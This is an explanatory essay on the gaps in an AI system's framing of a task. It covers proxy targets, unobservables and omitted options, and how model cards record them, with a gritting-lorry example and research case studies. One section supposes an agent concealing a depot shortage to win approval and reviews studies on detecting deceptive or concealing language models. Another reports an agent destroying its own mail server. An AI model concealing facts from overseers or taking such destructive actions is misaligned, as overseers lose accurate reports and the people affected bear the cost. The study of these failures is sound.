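# Telling overseers what an AI system's framing of a task leaves out

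## What an AI system's framing of a task is and what it can leave out

An AI system's framing of a task is the simplified version of the task that the system works on. It consists of a target (the quantity the system predicts or optimises), the inputs the system receives, the cases it covers, the options it compares and the assumptions it makes about its surroundings. Every system has a framing because no computer can calculate "keep people safe on icy roads". A developer, or now often the system itself, has to substitute something calculable. A framing gap is anything the framing leaves out that matters to the decision.

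Gaps in a framing matter most when someone else has to act on the result. An overseer is a person, team or system that must approve, correct or rely on an AI system's output, such as a doctor reading a risk score or an engineer signing off a plan. Overseers usually see the output but little of what lies behind it, and an output that makes sense within its framing gives them no reason to ask about the rest. AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, make this problem worse. People like agents partly because they need less instruction, but according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), that flexibility also obscures what the overseer has to deal with. When the instructions leave something unspecified, the agent makes its own choice, and the overseer may never learn what it chose.

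The idea took shape around 2019 in research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers had mostly measured whether a finished model treated groups equally, and a few began to study the choices made before the model is built. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, used the term "algorithmic frame" for the choice of data and labels within which engineers judge a model. They argued that engineers working inside that frame rarely question it, even though it may have been determined by what data happened to be available. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, drew on six months that one of them spent working in a corporate data science team, and described how its members settled on a framing through debate. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought in measurement theory from the social sciences, where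 researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status.

### Five places where a gap can sit

In an invented example, a town has two gritting lorries, and on cold evenings an AI system lists the streets for them to salt overnight. The town's roads manager, who is the overseer, reads the list at six o'clock and approves it.

The town wants fewer injuries on ice, but the system predicts how many collisions drivers will report to the police on each street, because the town has ten years of those reports. This is a gap in the target. A pedestrian who slips and breaks a wrist goes to hospital and never appears in a police report, so the steep footpath outside the care home ranks near the bottom every night, and would do so even if the predictions were perfect.

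In real projects, substitutions can accumulate. Passi and Barocas followed a company they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells them to dealers as "leads". Management wanted better leads. The team defined a good lead as one that a dealer could finance, and used dealers' decisions as the measure of that. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team fell back on credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. People in the business believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, so the task became sorting leads into those above and below 500. Each step was reasonable, but together they meant that someone just under 500 might never reach a dealer, even if dealers had financed such people before. CarCorp eventually halted the project because the model did barely better than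 chance near the threshold, not because of the substitutions. Passi and Barocas don't claim that the earlier version was plainly better, since matching leads to dealers' past decisions could have carried the dealers' biases forward.

The gritting system's inputs are road temperatures, traffic counts and the forecast. At four in the afternoon a water main bursts on Mill Lane and water runs across the road. The manager drives past it on her way back to the office, but the system has no record of it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard term "unobservables" for facts like this, which influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model. A person may well know them. A worker on a child-abuse hotline hears the caller, and a doctor notices a patient's mood, while the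 software has only records. Person and software should therefore work well together, but in the field studies the paper cites, people were often unaware of which information only they had. The manager may assume that the list already accounts for the leak.

An AI system's framing may not cover every case, so the system can meet situations its designers did not prepare it for. For example, a system that learned from ten winters of ordinary frost may face a forecast of freezing rain. Selling it to a hillier town would cause much the same problem, which Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. They warn that a tool may transfer badly even from one court district to another. The missing case can also be an everyday one. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding that Universal Credit, the British benefits system, measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling month. A worker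 who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could look like someone earning £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

A framing can also leave out options. The system can only put streets in order. It cannot propose closing Mill Lane for the night or sending two people with a bag of salt to the footpath, so the manager may approve the best possible order on an evening when the order hardly matters. Selbst and colleagues call the extreme version the solutionism trap, in which a team that begins with the technology never considers whether to build it at all. Agents can do far more than sort a list, but they can overlook options too. In an incident that *Agents of Chaos* (2026) analyses, an agent trying to protect one person's secret destroyed its own mail server, when it could have asked that person to change a password.

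That agent had also made a bad assumption about its surroundings, because its owner needed the server too. The gritting list rests on similar assumptions, including that both lorries will start, the depot has enough salt and the drivers will follow the list. Another is that traffic will stay on the streets where it was counted, but motorists will move to the salted streets once the town publishes the list. Selbst and colleagues call this the ripple effect trap. They give a related example from American courts, where software scores defendants and a judge then decides whether to release them before trial. The developer might guarantee that certain score thresholds keep racial disparity below some figure. A judge who follows the scores only some of the time in effect changes those thresholds, so the guarantee may no longer hold.

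The five places overlap. The burst main is missing from the inputs, and if no main burst in any of the ten winters, it is missing from the cases too. The label matters little as long as somebody finds the gap.

### Notation

Researchers who study decision support, in which software gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who then decides, have settled on four letters to represent part of an AI system's framing of a task.

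| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | the inputs available to the model | road temperatures, traffic counts, forecast |
| Z | unobservables: facts that affect the outcome and that the model lacks | the burst main on Mill Lane |
| Y | the proxy target, which the model predicts | collisions that drivers report to the police |
| Y* | the target of interest, which Y stands for | injuries on ice |

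*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses these letters in a causal framework for proxy targets and splits model building into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer decides how Y* relates to recorded data. In the prediction step, the developer trains a model to predict the result of the measurement step from X. Developers can check the prediction step by testing the model on held-out data, but they can't check the measurement step this way because nobody has recorded Y*. High accuracy on Y is therefore evidence about the prediction step alone. Several of the published methods the paper reviews skip the measurement step by treating Y and Y* as the same thing.

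The letters represent gaps in the target and the inputs. Cases, options and surroundings have no symbols of their own, which may be why there is less experimental research on them.

### How a gap differs from an error and from uncertainty

An ordinary error is a failure by the framing's own standard. If the system predicts no collisions on Station Road and drivers report three, the records will show the error and the developer can fix the model. On the footpath, by contrast, the system makes no mistake about Y, and the records that might have exposed the problem have the same gap as the records it learned from. Passi and Barocas write that when training and test data carry the same wrong labels, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes".

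Comparing the system with another one may not reveal what its framing leaves out either. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. It measures new crimes by counting new arrests. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but this would give what Jacobs and Wallach call a false sense of security, since arrests miss some crimes and include some innocent people.

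Gaps are also hard to spot because nothing on the page marks them. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that has AI agents review real software specifications, sorts the flaws into omissions, ambiguities, inconsistencies and ineffective provisions. The agents did worst on omissions, meeting 22.8% of the criteria on average.

A gap in an AI system's framing often won't show up as low confidence. The usual measures divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world and which no better model would remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance. These measures take the input as fixed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down once a system talks with a user, who may have left out facts or not yet settled on the task. The uncertainty created by an ambiguous question looks irreducible, but it becomes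 reducible once the system can ask what the user meant.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, keep the old division and add a term to it. Let x be the input as the system received it and z the complete version that the user had in mind. Let p be the true probabilities of the outcomes given x, p_z the true probabilities given z, and q the model's prediction. With the logarithmic scoring rule, the expected loss is

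E[H(p_z)] + E[KL(p_z ∥ p)] + KL(p ∥ q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, KL measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and E averages over the possible values of z. The term on the left is the chance that remains even with complete information. The middle term, which they call specification uncertainty, is what the system could expect to gain from learning z. The last is the model's own shortcoming.

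Suppose the gritting system gives two streets a 50% probability of ice, which is one bit of uncertainty each. The forecast for Bridge Street is right at freezing point, and no further information would settle whether ice will form, so all of the uncertainty is chance. For Mill Lane, the system has a garbled message from the water company that is equally likely to mean a burst main, which would make ice certain, or a routine test, which would mean no ice. All of this is specification uncertainty, and a phone call would remove it. The manager sees the same 50% for both streets, so can't tell from the figure that a phone call would help with Mill Lane.

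Experiments suggest that the distinction has some practical use. Vashurin and colleagues tested how well each quantity picked out the ambiguous questions in a set of 1,971, of which 1,141 were ambiguous. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, total uncertainty scored 0.52 with each of two Gemma language models, while specification uncertainty scored 0.66 and 0.67. On a different set, which paired intact questions with damaged copies, total uncertainty did nearly as well as specification uncertainty (0.74 and 0.76, against 0.78 and 0.77), so it does sometimes reflect a gap in the question.

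But the method averages only over completions to which the model assigns some probability. If the system never receives a message about the burst main and gives that possibility no weight, the leak adds nothing to the score. The method also requires the set of possible answers to stay the same after clarification, so it cannot detect missing options or a wrong target.

### Three states of the system

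When an AI system's output doesn't mention a gap, the system may be in any of three states, which call for different remedies.

The system may not represent the gap at all, as with the burst main in the original example. Questioning a system can't reveal a leak it has no trace of, so somebody has to supply the missing fact or connect a new source of data.

An AI system may also represent the gap without mentioning it. Suppose the gritting system is an agent with access to the town's email. It has read that the Sunday market is moving to Mill Lane, but it keeps the normal plan and returns only a list of streets. The overseer can ask about its assumptions or require a statement of them with every list, though it is unclear how far to trust such statements. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that no current agentic system frames the problem it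 is solving. They count flagging ambiguity among the activities that AI systems so far display but do not really carry out. Their argument is theoretical, but it is a reason not to take a few flags as proof that the agent looked for gaps.

Finally, the system may conceal what its framing leaves out. Suppose training rewarded the agent for producing lists that managers approve. When the depot is short of salt, the agent omits the shortage because mentioning it would lead the manager to reject the list. Asking the agent what it left out is a poor remedy, because it may also hide the shortage in its answer. The overseer needs evidence that does not depend on the agent's account, such as the depot's stock records or a reading of the model's internal activity.

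All three states produce the same list of streets, so telling them apart takes some care. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it, which looks like deceit, though nothing in the machine aims to mislead. Shkolnikov proposes testing whether a model's preference for the misleading answer changes with what it stands to gain by misleading and with what the recipient already knows. In experiments on two families of openly available models, the recipient's knowledge affected the preference in some set-ups. Other outputs looked deceptive but had no such mechanism behind them. Shkolnikov adds that finding such a mechanism does not show that the aim originated in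 the model, since the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

Another of Shkolnikov's points makes it harder to tell whether a system has no gap in its framing or has one and doesn't mention it. A user might ask a language model to pick a secret number and reply only "DONE", then ask for the number some turns later. If the model answers 7, that does not establish that it had chosen 7 before the question, because the question changed the state that produced the answer. Similarly, if the manager asks whether the agent took account of the market and it says it did, the reply does not establish that it had considered the market before she brought it up.

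Concealment is even harder to confirm from outside. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to detect when a language model was hiding knowledge. The classifiers beat human judges on smaller models but did no better than chance on every model with more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

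## How to find what a framing leaves out

A reviewer can find many framing gaps without asking the system anything, which helps when the system's own account may be wrong. The reviewer still needs to know what the system predicts, where its data came from and what decisions people were making while the data built up. A thorough search can turn up more gaps than an overseer has time to read, so the reviewer should finish by ranking them.

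### Drawing the diagram

The first step is to write down the target of interest, Y\*, next to the proxy, Y, and draw how Y came to stand for Y\*. Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Their diagram includes X, Z, Y, Y\* and the decision, D, which in the gritting example is the choice of streets to salt. Arrows run from the road temperatures (X) and the burst main (Z) to D, although only the manager, not the system, can respond to the burst main. An arrow also runs from injuries on ice (Y\*) to police reports (Y), and D has arrows to both because salt prevents accidents.

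The arrows out of D matter most. If software helps someone count the jellybeans in a photograph, their answer doesn't change the number of jellybeans, so the reviewer only has to check that the recorded label measures the right thing. When decisions do change outcomes, the records show only what happened after the decisions people actually made. Guerdan and colleagues list five ways the recorded target can then mislead.

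Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y\* and Y, and it is the only one of the five that also affects the jellybean task. Examples include the care-home footpath and an employer that records managers' reviews rather than how well people work.

Intervention effects arise when past decisions changed the outcomes that the model learns from. A school may want to know which pupils would fail without a tutor, but its records include pupils who passed because they had one. If the town has salted Church Hill every frosty night for ten years, the hill will have had few collisions, and a model that doesn't account for the salting will rank it as safe.

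With selective labels, the outcome appears in the records only after one of the possible decisions. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail.

Selection bias means that facts in X or Z influenced those past decisions, so the records include few people from some groups. If judges rarely granted bail to members of some group, a model that predicts re-arrest has few examples from that group to learn from and will probably be less accurate for its members.

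Confounding occurs when a factor missing from the model's data influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose the gritting crews used to salt extra streets wherever they saw black ice. Those streets might then show more collisions than others, and a developer trying to allow for the effect of salt could conclude that it causes accidents. The usual statistical methods for estimating causal effects can't fully correct this, because the ice is not in the data.

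A reviewer can't work out the diagram's arrows from the data alone. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of visa decisions, where records from a system in which religion affects who gets a visa can look identical to records from one in which it doesn't. The reviewer therefore has to talk to people who know how the work was done. The diagram also covers only part of what an agent does, because Guerdan and colleagues designed it for models that predict a label and left out text generation and tasks with many steps.

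The Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child-welfare software, is a quick check on the finished diagram. The reviewer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still be worrying. For the gritting system, the remaining worry would be pedestrians. If the town has hospital records, the developer can also test whether a model trained on police reports predicts hospital visits. Poor predictions would be evidence against the proxy.

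Most experiments on how people use decision support have avoided these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies, most of them from 2018 to 2022, and found that 66 assumed that the proxy was the target, that the person and the model had the same facts, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Of the other six, two gave people facts that the model lacked (both used house prices), one dealt with measurement error in labels for toxic comments, and one dealt with selection bias in hiring. The last two concerned court decisions, where people care about things besides predicted risk, such as a defendant's liberty. None of the 72 tested how decisions affect outcomes or studied several of these problems together.

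### A health score that predicted cost

Outcome measurement error can do a lot of harm in a system that passes every ordinary test. American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many have used commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million people a year when *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them. The researchers had the tool's inputs, target and scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

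The programme was for people with the greatest health needs (Y\*). The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year (Y) from the previous year's insurance claims, excluding race. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software treated Black and White patients alike when judged on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at equal scores.

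Both findings hold because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Even insured people may go without care if they are poor, live far from a clinic or distrust doctors, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

The better-known of two sets of figures on how this affected eligibility for help comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues took the original scores and kept replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is an estimate of the share needed to remove the gap, and no model they trained achieved it.

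The other figures come from three new models, which the researchers trained on the hospital's data with the same inputs and method but different targets. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
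| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, although each model was still reasonably good at finding patients who ranked high on the other targets. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy would have had little warning of how much the choice of target changed the group's racial makeup.

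Doctors saw extra information about each patient and had a large say in who enrolled, but their final decisions did little to close the gap. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

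When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the target with an index combining predicted cost and predicted health, and kept everything else the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

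There was some reason to choose cost as the target. These programmes aim partly to save money, and a Society of Actuaries review had judged the ten most widely used tools on how well they predicted cost. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Changing the target can narrow a gap, but the new target needs the same scrutiny as the old one.

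### Past treatment in the records

Intervention effects can be harder to spot because the proxy may look like exactly the right thing to predict. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the models, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

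The team took the rule to doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account of the project. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The team needed to know the risk of sending someone home, but the records showed the risk after whatever care each patient had received. A hospital that followed the model could have sent asthmatics home because intensive care had saved earlier ones. Testing the model on held-out records would not have exposed the problem, because those records reflected the same treatment.

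The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 for distinguishing patients who died from patients who lived, where 0.5 means guessing. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight, scored 0.77. The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried more about what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network might predict a lower risk for them, and nobody would know why. The team chose logistic regression, where they could see and change the weight on asthma.

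Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of these patients with a readable model that was also accurate. It adds up a separate contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y records whether the patient died, E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts that probability to a scale on which contributions can be added, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ shows the same for a pair of inputs. The model scored 0.86, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.84 on the same patients. A reviewer could look through its 56 terms and delete or redraw any of them.

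Asthma lowered the predicted risk again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can indicate kidney damage. Doctors apparently don't order it for people who seem healthy. The missing result therefore reflects the doctor's impression of the patient, which the model has no direct access to.

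This inspection works only if a reviewer finds a curve surprising. The asthma rule looks odd even to people with no medical training. If aggressive treatment had merely made cancer look less dangerous than it is, the curve would still have sloped in the expected direction, and a reviewer would probably have accepted it. Large neural networks, including language models, don't have a short list of curves to inspect.

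### Comparing experts' decisions with recorded outcomes

A developer can switch to a better target only if the data contain one. If they don't, the past decisions of experienced people may be the best available record of what matters. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) tried using such decisions from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's workers decide which calls to investigate in order to find children at risk. The county later gave them software that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. That target misses at-risk children whom the county can protect without removing them.

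The researchers trained two models on the same recorded information from 46,544 calls made from 2010 to 2014, before the software arrived. One predicted whether removal from the home would follow within two years, and the other predicted whether the worker would choose to investigate. The researchers then compared both models with two outcomes not used to train either one: whether the investigator substantiated the allegation and whether the agency offered the family services. The model of workers' decisions was substantially better at identifying these cases but much worse at identifying removals. The workers had evidently been responding to kinds of risk that the official target left out.

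This comparison reveals the unobservables, such as what the worker heard on the phone, only indirectly. Both models use only X, so anything the model of decisions gets right must have left some trace in X. When a well-calibrated model predicts decisions from X with 95% confidence, it is right about 95% of the time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such decisions don't depend on Z. If the two models disagree about such a case, the likely explanation is a gap in the target rather than in the inputs.

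Expert decisions that X does not predict may reflect unobservables, but they are weak evidence of them, because the experts may disagree with one another or the model of their decisions may be poor. A better test is whether adding the expert's actual decision to X improves a prediction of the outcome. If it does, the expert probably knew something that the records lack.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also used the experts' decisions to repair the target. Only one worker had handled each call, and workers on different shifts get different kinds of calls, so a confident prediction might reflect one person's habits. The researchers therefore estimated how each prediction would change if a given worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They treated experts as consistent where many workers pulled the prediction the same way, or where no single worker made a noticeable difference. The new training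 target is then

Yᴬ = D where the experts are consistent, and Y everywhere else.

A model trained on this mixture predicted removals about as well as the model trained on removals, and it found more of the substantiated cases and more of the families who were offered services.

But when an expert and a model disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Suppose the gritting crews always skip Chapel Row, which the system ranks near the top. They may know that a warm pipe under the road keeps it clear, or they may hate reversing a lorry down it. Their record of decisions would look the same either way. Their consistency doesn't show that they're right, because a whole profession can share a mistake or a prejudice.

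De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this danger using emergency-room records and 20 imaginary triage experts. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the model trained on the mixed target scored 0.602 when every expert turned away every woman, while a model trained on outcomes alone scored 0.795. The method withstood less uniform bias, scoring 0.807 when every expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, because those decisions were not predictable enough to count as consistent.

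A large change in how often the model selects each group may be a warning sign. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the simulations where it worked. But a shift can also be a sign of success. If doctors' decisions had corrected the health-cost score, the Black share of the selected patients should have changed.

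Recorded outcomes can't always settle the disagreement. The county learns what an investigation would find only by investigating, so it can't check either model on the calls that workers dismissed. Agreement can also mislead. A doctor who expects a patient to die may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast. The records would match both the doctor's forecast and the model's, even if treatment could have saved the patient. Resolving such cases takes evidence from elsewhere, such as the substantiation records in Allegheny County or a conversation with the crew that skips Chapel Row.

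### Ranking gaps by their effect on the decision

Some gaps matter a great deal and others would never change what anyone does. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, provide a way to measure the difference. Let S(d, ω) be the payoff from decision d when the true state of the world is ω. Let R(V) be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has information V, knows how likely each state is given V, and always makes the best choice. If M stands for the model's predictions and V for what a person knows, the value of the person's knowledge beyond the model is

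ACIV(V; M) = R(M ∪ V) − R(M)

where ACIV stands for agent-complementary information value and M ∪ V means having both.

Guo and colleagues illustrate payoffs with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, and the same numbers can be used for salting Mill Lane. Leaving the lane unsalted when ice forms loses 100 points, salting it when no ice forms loses 50, and the other two combinations lose nothing. If the system predicts a 20% chance of ice on each of 100 evenings, and ice forms on 20 of them, never salting loses 20 × 100 = 2,000 points and always salting loses 80 × 50 = 4,000. With only the system's prediction, the best policy is never to salt, which loses an average of 20 points an evening.

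Now suppose the manager can see whether water is running across the road. It is on 10 of the 100 evenings, and ice forms on 9 of those. She salts the lane on those 10 evenings and wastes the salt once, so she loses 50 points. She leaves it unsalted on the other 90, and ice forms on 11 of them, so she loses 1,100 points. Her average loss falls from 20 points an evening to 11.5, so knowing about the water is worth 8.5 points an evening.

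She can also see whether the sky is clear. Ice forms on 14 of the 50 clear evenings and 6 of the 50 cloudy ones, so the sky is relevant. But with these penalties, salting is worthwhile only if the chance of ice is above one in three, and the chance is 28% on clear evenings and 12% on cloudy ones. She would leave the lane unsalted either way, so knowing about the sky is worth nothing. If the penalty for unsalted ice were 250 points, perhaps because the lane leads to the care home, salting would be worthwhile when the chance of ice is above one in six. Knowing about the sky would then be worth 7 points an evening, and knowing about the water 12.

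The same arithmetic works for a missing option. With the original point values, suppose that closing the lane overnight loses 15 points whatever the weather. Having this option saves 5 points an evening for a manager who doesn't know about the water, but nothing for one who does, because salting loses fewer points on the wet evenings and leaving the lane open loses fewer on the rest.

Scoring gaps one at a time can therefore give the wrong ranking. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the reverse of this measure, the value that an AI system adds to what a person knows, and points out that two pieces of evidence can be worth more together than separately, because neither may be strong enough to change the decision alone. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) accounts for overlaps with the Shapley value, which is the average of what a piece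 of information adds across all the orders in which someone could receive the pieces.

To estimate the measure from records, a developer trains one predictor on the model's outputs together with V and another on the outputs alone, then finds the best decision under each and averages the difference in payoff. When V has not been recorded, which is often the case, the person's past decisions can stand in for it, since any information that people use should show up in what they decide. Guo and colleagues did something similar with chest X-rays, using blood tests as the true state, and found that radiologists' written reports added information to the predictions of all five image models they tried. Such a result shows that people know something the model lacks, but not what it is.

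A poor choice of ω produces a poor ranking. If the town measures payoffs in collisions that drivers report to the police, the manager's knowledge of who uses the care-home footpath will have no value, because it doesn't help predict those reports. The reviewer has to choose ω before ranking anything.

The measure is also an upper limit, because real people are not ideal decision-makers. In an experiment with 421 people, Guo and colleagues tested the reverse case, where an AI system supplies what people lack. They built two equally accurate models, one of which had more to add to people's own estimates. As the measure predicted, that model reduced people's average error more, but the difference was small (6.2 percentage points versus 6.0, with overlapping margins of error).

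This is hard partly because people seldom know how reliable each source is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a person can still be sure of benefiting if the AI system's errors are negatively correlated with their own, meaning the two tend to err in opposite directions. Without such a guarantee, useful information can go unused. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the judgments of 5,524 people who tried to spot faked videos. The AI system's predictions alone carried about 65% of the information value available for the task, but the decisions people made with its help carried only about 30%.

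## Writing the gaps into model cards and system cards

After a reviewer has found and ranked the gaps in a framing, someone has to record them where an overseer will see them. The usual place is a model card, a standard document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- or two-page record to accompany every released model. The proposal was a response to failures such as face recognition that worked badly on darker-skinned women, which became known only after companies had deployed the software and the people it failed complained.

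### What the template covers

The card has nine sections, each with prompts for the developer to answer. The right-hand column shows which of the five kinds of gap (target, inputs, cases, options and surroundings) each section could record.

| Section | What the developer fills in | Gaps it could record |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | developer, date, version, type of model, input features | inputs, in part |
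| Intended use | expected uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | cases |
| Factors | groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance, and which of them the tests covered | cases |
| Metrics | performance measures and the reasons for choosing them, decision thresholds, margins of error | target, in part |
| Evaluation data | test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, any filtering | cases |
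| Training data | the same details, or at least the mix of groups | cases |
| Quantitative analyses | results for each factor and for combinations of factors | none directly |
| Ethical considerations | sensitive data, effects on health or safety, risks, precautions | surroundings, in part |
| Caveats and recommendations | anything else, including groups missing from the test data | any, if the developer thinks of it |

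Model cards cover missing cases better than other gaps. In the Factors section, the developer lists what is likely to affect performance and what the tests covered, and explains any difference. For a model that detects smiles in photographs, Mitchell and colleagues listed gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but they had tested only gender and age because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the rest.

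The model card template has no prompt about what the predicted quantity stands for. Breaking results down by group, the card's main safeguard, wouldn't have exposed the problem with the health software that used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its developer could have completed all nine sections honestly without revealing that problem.

Model cards also have no field for facts that users know and the model lacks, or for assumptions about how people will act on the output. The closest they come to a field for missing options is a suggestion, under Intended Use, that the developer recommend a different model if it would suit the user better. Recommending another model wouldn't help a roads manager who ought to close the street.

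A careful developer can still record such gaps, as Mitchell and colleagues did in both of their sample cards. The smile card warns against using the model to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs judged appearance, not feeling. The card for Jigsaw's model, which scores online comments for toxicity, discloses that the model ignores a user's history for privacy reasons. But the emotion warning is under Intended Use, the note on user history is under Ethical Considerations, and the definition of "toxic" is under Training Data, so a reader looking for gaps has to search the whole card. If the card doesn't mention a proxy, the reader can't tell whether the proxy is harmless or the developer never thought about it.

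Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the person who writes it. They recommended using cards alongside other checks, such as outside audits.

### What developers write

Apart from what laws such as the EU AI Act require for some models, developers decide how much of the template to complete. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted which sections developers had filled in on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. Of those cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Only 30.1% of the limitations sections, or about one in twenty of all cards, discussed limits of the data. Cards for the most popular models were fuller, but only 39% of the top 100 had a limitations section.

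More recent audits have found fuller cards, but the sections that matter most for framing gaps are still often missing or brief. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, and roughly 60% out-of-scope uses. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the higher figures don't show that practice improved after 2022.

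Mamirov and colleagues also counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a reader may not know where to look. They propose a standard template with fields for energy use and for attempts to get around the model's refusals, but no field for a proxy target.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared published guidelines on AI ethics with ten real cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending on Hugging Face. All ten described the data and results, but explanations of what influences accuracy were scarce. Those explanations belong in the template's Factors section, so developers seem to skip the section where they would most directly report something missing.

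Even a card with a safety section may not help an overseer much. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields on safety. Many of these fields contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and didn't describe the tests, the failures the developer saw or the conditions that made those failures worse. The number of governance-related keywords in a card was almost unrelated to the model's popularity and depended mostly on the developer, which suggests that user demand isn't pushing developers to write more.

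Chae and colleagues point to another common omission. Developers often train a model on text or ratings from an older model but rarely disclose this in a standard way. The new model may inherit the older one's behavior, including when it refuses a request, and people who build on the new model can't tell where that behavior came from.

### What system cards disclose about tests

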